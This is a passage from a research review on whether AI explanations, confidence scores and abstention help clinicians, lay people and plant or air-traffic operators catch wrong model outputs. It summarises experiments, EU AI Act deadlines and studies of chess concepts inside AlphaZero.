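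With ten right outputs and two wrong ones, the text still raised average accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. Relative to the prediction alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points on photographs the classifier got right and lowered it by 6.5 on those it got wrong. If those effects stayed the same for other classifiers, text would give higher average accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. At the accuracy in the experiment, text would stop being worthwhile if accepting a wrong output did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as is probably the case when the wrong output misses a melanoma.

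Nearly all of the average improvement came from ordinary moles. Across all four forms of advice, people became 11 points better at recognising them, which may have spared some people a needless visit to the doctor. They became only half a point better at recognising melanomas, a difference that could easily be chance.

The misleading texts rarely contained invented signs. For one harmless but irregular mole that the classifier called a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Lopsidedness is a textbook sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have it too, and a lay reader doesn't know how much weight to give it. Lay people also trusted poor texts. When the classifier was right, texts that dermatologists had rated as poor still improved lay people's accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than heat maps or similar photographs did. *The benefits of medical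 AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account from MIT by Zewe, reports that people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, and were more confident in their wrong answers after reading them.

### Did the clinicians resist wrong advice?

The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors, with an average of six years in practice, a much harder task. They had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, from hundreds of skin diseases. Without advice, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three was right 16.1% of the time. Advice in any form improved both figures, again in percentage points:

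| Form of advice | First diagnosis right | One of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Clinicians did best with the prediction alone on the first diagnosis, but the heat-map group gained most when any of the three diagnoses counted. The differences between the forms of advice were not significant, so it is safer to conclude that explanations added no clear benefit to the prediction than to say, as Zewe does, that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

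When the classifier was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, whatever the form of advice. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the doctors. This may be too generous, because people who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the classifier's wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy. Counting how often doctors adopted the classifier's wrong answer would test their resistance better.

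A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is stronger evidence, since the students relied more on the classifier than the doctors did. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they were never right when the classifier was wrong. The share of deferential people was about 7 points lower among doctors than among students, and also about 7 points lower among those who knew more about skin disease. But this measure doesn't separate deferring to the classifier from finding the cases difficult. A doctor who ignored the advice and got 11.5% of cases right would still have about a three-quarters chance of missing every case the classifier got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that people counted as deferential were less accurate before they saw any advice.

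Written explanations did have one benefit, which was to make the doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 with no advice. This could matter more in practice than a few points of accuracy, because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a biopsy or refer the patient.

### True explanations of false diagnoses

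The lopsided mole is an example of a more general problem, which Kayser, Menzat and colleagues studied directly in *Fool Me Once?* (2024). They asked 85 doctors and medical students to check a model's findings on chest X-rays. Each participant judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The model was right 70% of the time, and its written explanations imitated the wording of real radiology reports. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, which is separate from whether the diagnosis was right and whether the explanation was faithful to the model.

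Across all cases, participants were about equally accurate in the four conditions. But when the model's diagnosis was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. If the text accompanying a wrong diagnosis was relatively correct, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the model than when they saw no explanation.

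An explanation can correctly describe a cloudy patch and its position in the lung but be wrong about the cause, because infection, fluid and bleeding can all cloud an X-ray. In one of the cases, the model wrongly suggested bleeding, and the radiologists rated its explanations highly. A reader who checks such an explanation against the X-ray finds the patch and takes it as confirmation. Unlike a valid path through Fok and Weld's maze, a correct observation about an X-ray doesn't prove the answer right.

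Poor explanations, by contrast, helped participants reject wrong diagnoses but also made them less likely to accept right ones. When right diagnoses came with good explanations and wrong ones with poor explanations, text and heat map together made participants 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation. When the explanation's quality did not match whether the diagnosis was right, heat maps made them 4.9 points less accurate.

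The balance therefore depends on how often correct explanations accompany correct diagnoses and incorrect explanations accompany wrong ones. In this system, explanations for wrong diagnoses generally contained much less correct information, which supports the premise that errors tend to have odd-looking reasons. Kayser and colleagues chose cases to cover every level of explanation quality evenly, so mismatches may have been more common in the experiment than on a ward. A better language model could make mismatches more or less common, because it would make fewer false statements about correct diagnoses but might also find more true statements to support wrong ones.

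Participants' preferences were a poor guide to safety. On average, they ranked text first and heat maps last, below no explanation at all. They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) likewise reports that explanations in dermatologists' terms raised clinicians' trust and confidence without improving their diagnoses. However, a later eye-tracking study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, reports better accuracy, so such explanations may be able to improve diagnoses.

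### Difficulty and the effort of checking

Experiments disagree partly because the decisions they test differ in difficulty. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people guessed occupations from short biographies after being shown a model's prediction. About half also saw which words had influenced the prediction. The study's results come from 14 biographies that the model got wrong.

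To measure difficulty, the researchers recorded the share $a$ of people who picked the most popular answer when they had no advice. With five occupations to choose from, this share can't fall below 0.2, so they defined difficulty as

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

The difficulty $d$ is 0 if everyone picks the same occupation and 1 if people are guessing. A biography that 84% of people assign to a surgeon has a difficulty of 0.2, and one where 52% agree has a difficulty of 0.6.

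On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlighted words agreed with the wrong prediction less often than people who didn't. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights may have increased agreement. The change in the highlights' effect with difficulty was significant for agreement but not for accuracy, and the sample was only 14 biographies, so it is uncertain exactly where the benefit disappears.

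Explanations helped with easy decisions, although Chen and colleagues argued that people who already know the answer don't need one. Even on the easiest biographies, people chose the wrong occupation more often with the model's advice than without any. The prediction led some of them away from the correct answer they would have reached alone, and the highlights prevented some of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such explanations for easy, high-volume work, like clear cases in content moderation. For hard medical diagnoses, they recommend other approaches, such as references to the medical literature.

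Experiments with mazes, however, found that explanations can reduce over-reliance on a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes how Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed online workers a model's proposed exit from a maze, with explanations that took more or less effort to check. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce over-reliance, because following them was as much work as solving the maze. A path that changed colour where it hit a wall reduced it most, especially in the hardest mazes. In easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance, even this path made no difference.

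The two results are consistent because the tasks are difficult in different ways. A large maze takes longer than a small one, but it has a definite answer that anyone can confirm with enough effort. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, and rereading it may not resolve the ambiguity. Hard diagnoses are often ambiguous too, so a display that saves effort will not necessarily make them easier to check.

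Where a check can settle the matter, a simple calculation shows when it is worth the trouble. Let $q$ be the share of outputs that are right, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong one and $c$ the cost of a check that always finds the error. Checking pays when

$$(1-q)\,L > c$$

Suppose accepting a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour of an engineer's time and the model is right 95% of the time. Checking a diagnosis then saves three minutes on average, so a five-minute check isn't worth doing, but it becomes worthwhile if an explanation shortens it to one minute. If the model improves to 99%, the average saving falls to 36 seconds, and even the one-minute check takes longer than it saves. A wrong diagnosis in a power plant can do far more harm than wasting an hour, which justifies checks even when the model is nearly always right. But the operator has to know how harmful a mistake could be and have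 time to check.

As this calculation predicts, over-reliance fell when the researchers offered a bonus for correct solutions. Stanford HAI notes that few existing methods produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task itself.

### Whether people look at the evidence

A plant might make the model's diagnoses easier to check by telling the operator where to look. If the model diagnoses a leak at a particular valve, the display could show that the pressure should be lower downstream of the valve and name the gauge to read. This isn't an attribution, because the pressure should be lower there whether or not the model used that gauge.

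*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical version of this idea. Fifty-six medical students and doctors judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each saw 24 X-rays with a recommendation that was right 18 times and wrong 6 times. Half of the participants could open an evidence card that named the part of the image to inspect and the signs to look for, such as a blunted corner at the base of the lung. The card gave no diagnosis, confidence score or heat map.

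When the recommendation was wrong, participants who could open the card looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. This result is more encouraging than that of the intensive-care simulation, where doctors looked at explanations no more often when the advice was unsafe. However, Han and colleagues mainly measured where people looked, which is only a step towards catching an error. They found signs that participants with the card were less likely to accept wrong advice unchecked, but treated that result as exploratory. Kayser's experiment is also a reason for caution, because people can look carefully at a true sign and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

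Other experiments suggest that people often barely read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw a model's suggestion and then chose again. In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

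The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where participants had already picked the right answer and the model agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Participants spent 46% less time on the second decision when the model's suggestion matched their first choice than when it didn't. Saving effort this way makes sense, but it means explanations get the least attention when the person and the model have made the same mistake.

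People who spent longer reading did not make better decisions either. Those who took more than 20 seconds over the second choice were right 66.8% of the time, compared with 75.1% for those who took less than two seconds. Hard cases probably take longer, so this doesn't mean that reading did harm. The suggestions raised accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the model's 73%. Spillner and colleagues accept that online workers may not be suitable for this kind of study. An operator who is responsible for the result has more reason to read.

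### Deciding before seeing the advice

Explanations add fairly little time. Kayser's participants took 36 seconds per X-ray without one, about 40 with a heat map and about 43 with text. Asking people to commit to their own answer first takes longer, because they have to make a full unaided decision every time.

The evidence for having people decide first is mixed but mostly favourable. Spillner and colleagues summarise three earlier studies. Fogliato and colleagues found that people who decided first were less likely to agree with the model. Lower agreement alone doesn't show that people caught more errors, since they may also have rejected more right answers. Green and Chen found that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and model. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before accepting advice, one of which was deciding first. These reduced over-reliance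 more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Only this last study directly compares the effects of deciding first and explanations on over-reliance.

The skin experiments also varied when participants saw the advice. Half decided before seeing it, and the other half saw it first and later reconsidered without it. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, for both lay people and doctors. When the advice came with a written explanation, showing it first raised the share of deferential doctors by 19 percentage points. But the 153 doctors were split into eight groups of about 19, so the increase amounts to three or four people, and the measure of deference has the weakness already described.

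Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. This seems sensible where there is time, partly because it leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the model's answer. Zewe describes a variant in which the model then suggests other conditions to consider. In a control room, an operator facing an alarm may not have time to decide twice.

### Showing uncertainty and withholding answers

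A model can also give a confidence with each diagnosis. This confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, about 70% of the diagnoses given with 70% confidence are right. Low confidence is then a sign of error, like an odd-looking reason, and the earlier formula for overriding applies, with $s$ as the share of wrong diagnoses that have low confidence and $r$ as the share of right diagnoses that do. A hospital can measure both shares by running the model on past cases. To measure them for explanations, it would have to ask people which reasons look odd.

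Existing experiments give only indirect support for showing confidence scores. The scores worked without explanations in three of the tasks that Fok and Weld reviewed, but in the breast-cancer experiment they were among the details associated with lower accuracy. In the skin study, a prediction shown with a confidence score helped doctors about as much as any explanation did, but the study did not test the score separately.

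Calibration's main weakness is that it describes only groups of cases like those on which developers measured it. A plant model that has never before received readings from a broken thermometer may assign 97% confidence to a diagnosis based on them. A faithful attribution would show that the diagnosis depends on that thermometer, which could alert an operator who knows it is broken, so explanations can expose some errors that a confidence score does not reveal.

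The model can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is low and leaving the case to a person. In an invented example, 50 of a model's 1,000 diagnoses are wrong. The model withholds the 100 diagnoses it is least sure of, which include 30 of the wrong ones. The other 900 contain 20 errors, so the error rate among the diagnoses operators see falls from 5% to 2.2%.

Operators then have to diagnose 100 cases without help. The model would have got 70 of them right. If operators get 80 right, total errors fall from 50 to 40, but if they get only 60 right, errors rise to 60. Abstention therefore reduces errors only if people do better than the model on the cases where it abstains, and those cases may be hard for people too. The skin experiments offer some hope, because Xu and colleagues found that people did better than the classifier on atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the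 image, which it struggled with, although it tended to do better when signs of disease were subtle. For abstention to help, the classifier's confidence would have to be low in the cases where people do better.

One compromise is to show the answer with a warning. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, by Xu for Columbia DBMI, argues that health AI's answers should sometimes come with a warning not to rely on them heavily, because fluent text can hide uncertainty. This keeps the model's help available in difficult cases, but the clinicians in Jabbour's study were less accurate when they used a biased model, even with heat maps that could have alerted them to the problem.

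Neither a warning nor abstention stops the 20 confident errors in the example from reaching operators. Abstention may even make these errors harder to catch. With abstention, about 98% of the answers operators see are right, so each check is less likely to find an error and operators have less reason to check.

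## Studies of operators in simulators and control rooms

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged cases on a computer screen. On a ward or in a control room, staff can also examine the patient, read other instruments or ask a colleague, and any of these might expose a wrong output sooner than an explanation would. Simulators let researchers test this without putting anyone at risk.

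### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive-care ward

At Imperial College London, Festor and colleagues sent 38 intensive-care doctors on a ward round of six simulated patients with sepsis. Each patient was a mannequin that the doctor could examine, with a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and handover notes. A researcher played the bedside nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation with explanations on a large screen, and then chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

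The researchers had invented the recommendations, but the doctors thought they came from a real system that had done well on past data but had not yet been tested on new patients. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme over- or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a very large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

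| | Safe advice (152 trials) | Unsafe advice (76 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Doctor did at least one of these | Not reported | 92% |

The doctors therefore failed to stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in about six of those cases they didn't ask for help either. The abstract compares 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes requests for help. Including them would put the figure for safe advice between 36% and 65%. The doctors also wanted help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so part of the rise from 83% to 92% may reflect worry about the patient rather than suspicion of the system.

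Stopping safe advice isn't necessarily a mistake, because the right dose is uncertain and the doctor may have preferred another reasonable one. The companion paper by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, covers 19 of the doctors. They all had the same information about each patient, but their first choice of fluid dose typically differed from the group's average by 217 millilitres an hour.

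A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, but a system would need a far lower rate to be usable on a real ward. If 100 out of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop 83 of the unsafe ones and about 2,870 of the safe ones, so 97% of their interventions would block safe advice. If the advice is better on average than the doctors' own choices, as developers of sepsis advisers hope, these interventions would leave some patients worse off.

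Doctors can also reject advice and still drift towards it. Festor and colleagues measured this drift as

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{first dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{first dose}}$$

which is 0 for a doctor who ignores the advice and 1 for a doctor who copies it. Someone who starts at 0.1, sees a recommendation of 0.5 and ends at 0.2 has an influence of 0.25. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses actually moved much further after unsafe advice, by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.01, probably because the unsafe doses were further away to begin with. (Fluid doses moved less, by 40 millilitres an hour compared with 80.) The doctors who moved most towards unsafe doses tended to ask for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have corrected them. But counting only how many doctors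 would stop the machine probably makes them look better protected than they were.

Junior doctors (those with less than five years in intensive care) asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, and senior doctors in 28%. Juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, a difference that could easily be chance. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only when they can reach a senior doctor, in which case the tools' safety would depend partly on who is on shift.

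A colleague can also persuade a doctor to accept unsafe advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the doctor out of stopping the advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, first intended to stop an unsafe recommendation but then agreed to let it go ahead.

### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Their eyes came to rest on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Of these fixations, 94 were on the explanations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. That difference of about a quarter wasn't statistically significant, but Nagendran and colleagues calculated that they had too few doctors to detect it reliably. The doctors may well have looked at the explanations a little more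 often when the advice was unsafe, despite the reported finding that they didn't.

The screen showed four explanations at once:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the change in short-term mortality that the system predicted from changing the dose
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system in training

Doctors looked at each of the four explanations at least three times as much as expected by chance from the space it took up. The past cases drew the most gaze by this measure, yet doctors rated them the least useful, at 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. Perhaps the past cases took longer to read. Across all four explanations, the doctors' ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked.

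A bigger problem is that the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a doctor who studied them carefully would have found nothing specific to unsafe advice. Nagendran and colleagues chose this design to keep the experiment small, and they list it as a limitation. All the doctors also saw explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. The simulation shows how often doctors stop extreme errors when explanations are on the screen, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the explanations help.

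The doctors probably caught most of the errors by comparing the recommended dose with the one they had just chosen. They didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice, and Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the doctors weren't trying to find out what had gone wrong. But a doctor who has just seen that a patient's blood pressure is high doesn't need a second look to reject a huge dose of a drug that raises it.

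This kind of comparison works much less well for moderate errors. Doctors' own fluid doses typically differ from the average by 217 millilitres an hour, so a recommendation that is wrong by 150 looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Nagendran and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe cases extreme and say that borderline advice might produce different results. The doctors also had no time pressure and spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each case. They would probably catch fewer errors on a busy ward.

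### Importance scores in mining and paper making

In a control room, operators may have no judgment of their own to compare with the model's output, so they rely more on understanding the display. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a prototype with eight operators in copper mining and six in paper making. At the mine, the model forecast copper levels in flotation, which separates copper minerals from crushed rock. At the paper plant, it forecast Kappa, a measure of how well the pulping is going. The dashboard showed the forecast, an importance score for each sensor, the sensors' past readings, and bands indicating the accuracy of earlier forecasts.

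Most operators did not understand the table of importance scores at first. It still led them to check the highest-scoring sensors first, which is a sensible way to start an investigation. But operators who knew less about AI often thought a high score meant that the sensor's variable would cause the forecast change. They were then confused that Kappa was important for forecasting itself, because they didn't realize that almost any variable's recent values help to predict its next value without causing it.

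Zhang and colleagues found that operators normally think about the plant in terms of causes and effects, because their job is to change one thing in order to affect another. An operator might therefore understandably misread a score as identifying a cause. Even with a faithful explanation, this mistake may lead the operator to adjust the wrong part of the process, treating a symptom instead of its cause.

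Participants misunderstood other parts of the display too. Most thought the model could adjust the important variables by itself to improve the results, when it could only make forecasts. Both plants already had automatic controls, and the operators seem to have assumed the model was another one. An operator who believes the model is already dealing with a problem may wait when they should act. Some operators also mistook the accuracy bands for the range in which the process should stay. The researchers corrected them, but operators still generally did not use the bands to judge how far to trust a forecast.

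At the mine, operators couldn't see why the list of inputs included an encoded day of the month. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such inputs may be inappropriate for users with little experience of machine learning. Removing them would make the display easier to follow. However, the day of the month doesn't itself affect how copper floats, so if a forecast depends heavily on it, the model may have learned a coincidence from its training data, or something real, such as a monthly maintenance schedule. An operator would be well placed to tell which, but only if the display still shows the date.

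Zhang and colleagues also argue that operators have a better basis for deciding whether to trust a forecast when the explanation features the variables operators consider essential, even if the model relies on others. Such explanations could hide a model's oddities from the people best placed to notice them, as could the insulin explanations that He and colleagues adjusted to agree with medical knowledge.

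*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* is a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, the research project behind this study. Like NIST, it recommends evaluating a model's accuracy and its explanations separately. It adds that operators often don't distinguish between the two. If so, the quality of an explanation may sway them whether or not the forecast is right, as it did in Kayser's X-ray experiment.

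The study had fourteen people try out a prototype, so it can't show how often operators in general would make these mistakes. Proper training might prevent many of them. The evidence comes from interviews about forecasts. Zhang and colleagues don't report planting any wrong forecasts, so the study can't show whether the operators would have caught one.

### Air traffic control and a simulated chemical plant

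*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a display with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students at a French aviation school. In a realistic simulator, a program proposed new routes for aircraft that were about to come too close together. One version showed only the proposed route and the instructions to give the pilots. The other added a heat map of routes the program had tried, with green areas where the aircraft would stay more than seven nautical miles apart and red areas where they wouldn't.

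This heat map shows the options the program explored, not the inputs that influenced it, as an attribution would. The program searches through possible routes instead of applying a trained model. The map may be more useful to a controller than an attribution, because a controller who wonders whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right can check it. But a position error in the data would probably affect both the proposed route and the coloured areas, so the map would make a bad route look safe.

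The researchers recorded electrical activity from the controllers' scalps and estimated mental workload from the ratio of two brain rhythms, one that strengthens with effort and one that weakens. Workload was slightly but significantly lower with the heat map for both experts and students. Participants were also more willing to use the system with the heat map, though they did not expect it to help their performance more than the system without it.

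Lower workload could be good for safety if the map made the proposal quicker to check, or bad if it led controllers to check less. The study can't show which happened, because it did not measure how quickly or accurately controllers resolved the conflicts, and Cartocci and colleagues describe no condition with wrong advice.

The interviews were less favourable than the recordings. Experts preferred the plain display and worried that the heat map could clutter the screen and hide critical information. Some participants, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the program proposed a different one. This doubt is useful when the program is right, but it could also lead people to abandon a correct plan for a wrong one. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier work in which controllers valued explanations most when they disagreed with the system or had to document a decision, and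 often found them unnecessary when they agreed. Showing the map on request might suit both situations, but people who make the same mistake as the model would have little reason to ask for it, as with the student-dropout predictions.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on performance. In the study, 47 graduate engineering students dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, such as a failed pressure controller. All of them could see written procedures on the screen. One group also had an AI panel that named the likely root cause, listed the steps to take and suggested exact control settings, sometimes before the alarm went off.

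Students with the panel reacted faster, recovered from faults sooner and followed the correct procedure more accurately than students without it. But the consequences for the plant, such as shutdowns and overheating, were about the same in both groups. The panel helped least when several alarms came at once. Students who had it then became less accurate and found the work more demanding.

It's unclear whether the panel raised or lowered participants' awareness of the plant. Awareness increased according to the abstract and conclusion, but it was lower in the group with AI according to the detailed results. Lower awareness would matter a lot for catching errors, because someone who follows the suggested steps without keeping track of the pressure and temperature has little chance of noticing that a step is wrong.

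Abbas and colleagues did not test this because they treated the suggested settings as optimal. They measured a student's error as the distance between the student's settings and the system's, so a student who correctly overruled a bad suggestion would have scored badly. Training operators this way could teach them to comply with the system they are supposed to supervise.

The panel had one safeguard that did not depend on the operator. A learning algorithm calculated the exact setting, and a separate model built from expert knowledge supplied a range of acceptable values. If the exact setting fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range. Both models can make the same mistake, but the check takes no time and works equally well when the operator is tired.

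For nuclear power, Abbas and colleagues summarise a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students used a system that identified the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system reduced errors and decision time by 25% each. The summary mentions neither explanations nor wrong advice. The studies from mining, paper making, air traffic control and the chemical plant also include no reported test of wrong advice, so they do not show whether explanations help operators in those industries catch errors.

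### What the rules expect

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the EXPLAIN Project guidebook, Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use, including by interpreting the output correctly. As the guidebook presents them, these are mainly design requirements, so a developer couldn't satisfy them just by warning operators to check everything.

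These requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. The new dates, set out in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
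| AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices among the products with an August 2028 deadline, so that date applies to a high-risk dosing adviser that counts as a medical device. The deadline for a system in a power plant or an air traffic control centre depends on how the EU AI Act classifies the system and how the Act fits with the industry's own safety law.

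According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), organisations that provide or use AI systems must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate them. The mining and paper study suggests that training should, for example, teach staff that an importance score doesn't identify a cause, and tell them whether the model can act on the plant or only make forecasts.

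The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. But Data Protection Report explains that the EU's standards bodies can use this time to work out how providers can comply, and that providers who follow the published standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding obligations. Those standards could therefore largely determine what "effective" oversight means in practice.

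Cartocci and colleagues quote the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which treats explainability as one part of transparency, along with traceability and openness about a system's limitations. EASA expects explanations to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. This requires more than displaying the reasons for an output. For example, the air traffic heat map might be relevant and understandable but come at the wrong time for a controller with several aircraft to redirect.

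### Whether operators can meet these expectations

There is little evidence that operators can interpret the output correctly without training. Several of the mining and paper operators misread the scores, the accuracy bands or the purpose of the model, and explaining the bands to them made little difference. These operators knew their plants well, so general expertise doesn't seem to be enough.

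Whether people can oversee a system effectively depends on the errors they have to catch. Stopping 83% of extreme doses is useful, but a hospital could hardly rely on that alone if a machine gave drugs automatically. The doctors who achieved this figure had examined each patient and chosen a dose before seeing the machine's. A controller or plant operator who sees the system's proposal before forming a plan would be less able to catch errors, and none of these studies measured how much less.

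Engineers can find some model errors in advance, when they have more time than an operator does during an alarm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares explanations to debuggers that help engineers find and repair shortcuts in a model, and notes that using them takes a lot of labour. An engineer who finds that a forecast depends on the day of the month can spend a week investigating and then retrain the model.

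Nagendran and colleagues outline a better experiment, in which doctors would receive safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Comparing the six combinations would show whether good explanations help doctors reject unsafe advice, and whether they also make doctors reject more safe advice. Air traffic controllers and plant operators could take the same test in simulators.

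The main obstacle is the number of people it would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ in the share of unsafe recommendations that people stop, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

unsafe recommendations, if one treats them as independent. If explanations raised the share from 83% to 90%, that would be about 370 per group. With two unsafe cases per doctor, as at Imperial, each group would need about 185 doctors. A rise to 95% would take only about 103 unsafe recommendations, or 52 doctors per group. Giving each doctor more unsafe cases would reduce these numbers but make the simulation less realistic.

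## Knowledge that people have taken from models

To catch an error, an operator has to judge one output in a few minutes. Learning from a model is slower, because someone has to extract a pattern that is true and that other people can use. Most of the evidence that people can do this comes from board games and mathematics, where answers are fairly easy to check.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

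DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search program uses the network to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) checked whether the network contained anything that human players would recognise.

Researchers studying AlphaZero began with concepts that conventional chess programs already calculate, from simple ones, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to complicated ones, such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move). For each concept, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity that predicts the concept's value in a position. Probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the internal activity than from the raw description of the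 board, so the network must have been computing something relevant to them. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluations depended mainly on how many pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run produced the concepts in much the same way.

A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, not causation. Their probes also reconstructed the concepts incompletely. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of a different chess network encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that players lack, or may hold familiar ones in a form that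 probes can't read.

### Searching for concepts that players lack

A probe can detect only concepts that someone has already named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find concepts without naming them first. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of their study, describes a search in several stages.

The researchers first collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 rating points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the other, so the disagreements probably involved ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, AlphaZero's search provided a best line of play and some inferior lines.

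The network's activity in any position is a long list of numbers, with 16,384 of them in one of the two layers that the researchers used. They treated a concept as a direction in this space, which means a list of weights $v$ that gives each position a score. If $z_t^{+}$ is the activity after $t$ moves of the best line and $z_t^{-}$ the activity after $t$ moves of an inferior one, they looked for

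$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the better line as in the worse one. The researchers reversed it for plans that work by avoiding something. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights keeps most of them at zero, so the direction contains little that is irrelevant. If each position had only two numbers, say (3, 1) in the better line and (1, 4) in the worse one, the weights (1, 0) would satisfy the condition, giving scores of 3 and 1. Weights of zero would also satisfy the condition as stated, so the comparison needs some positive margin.

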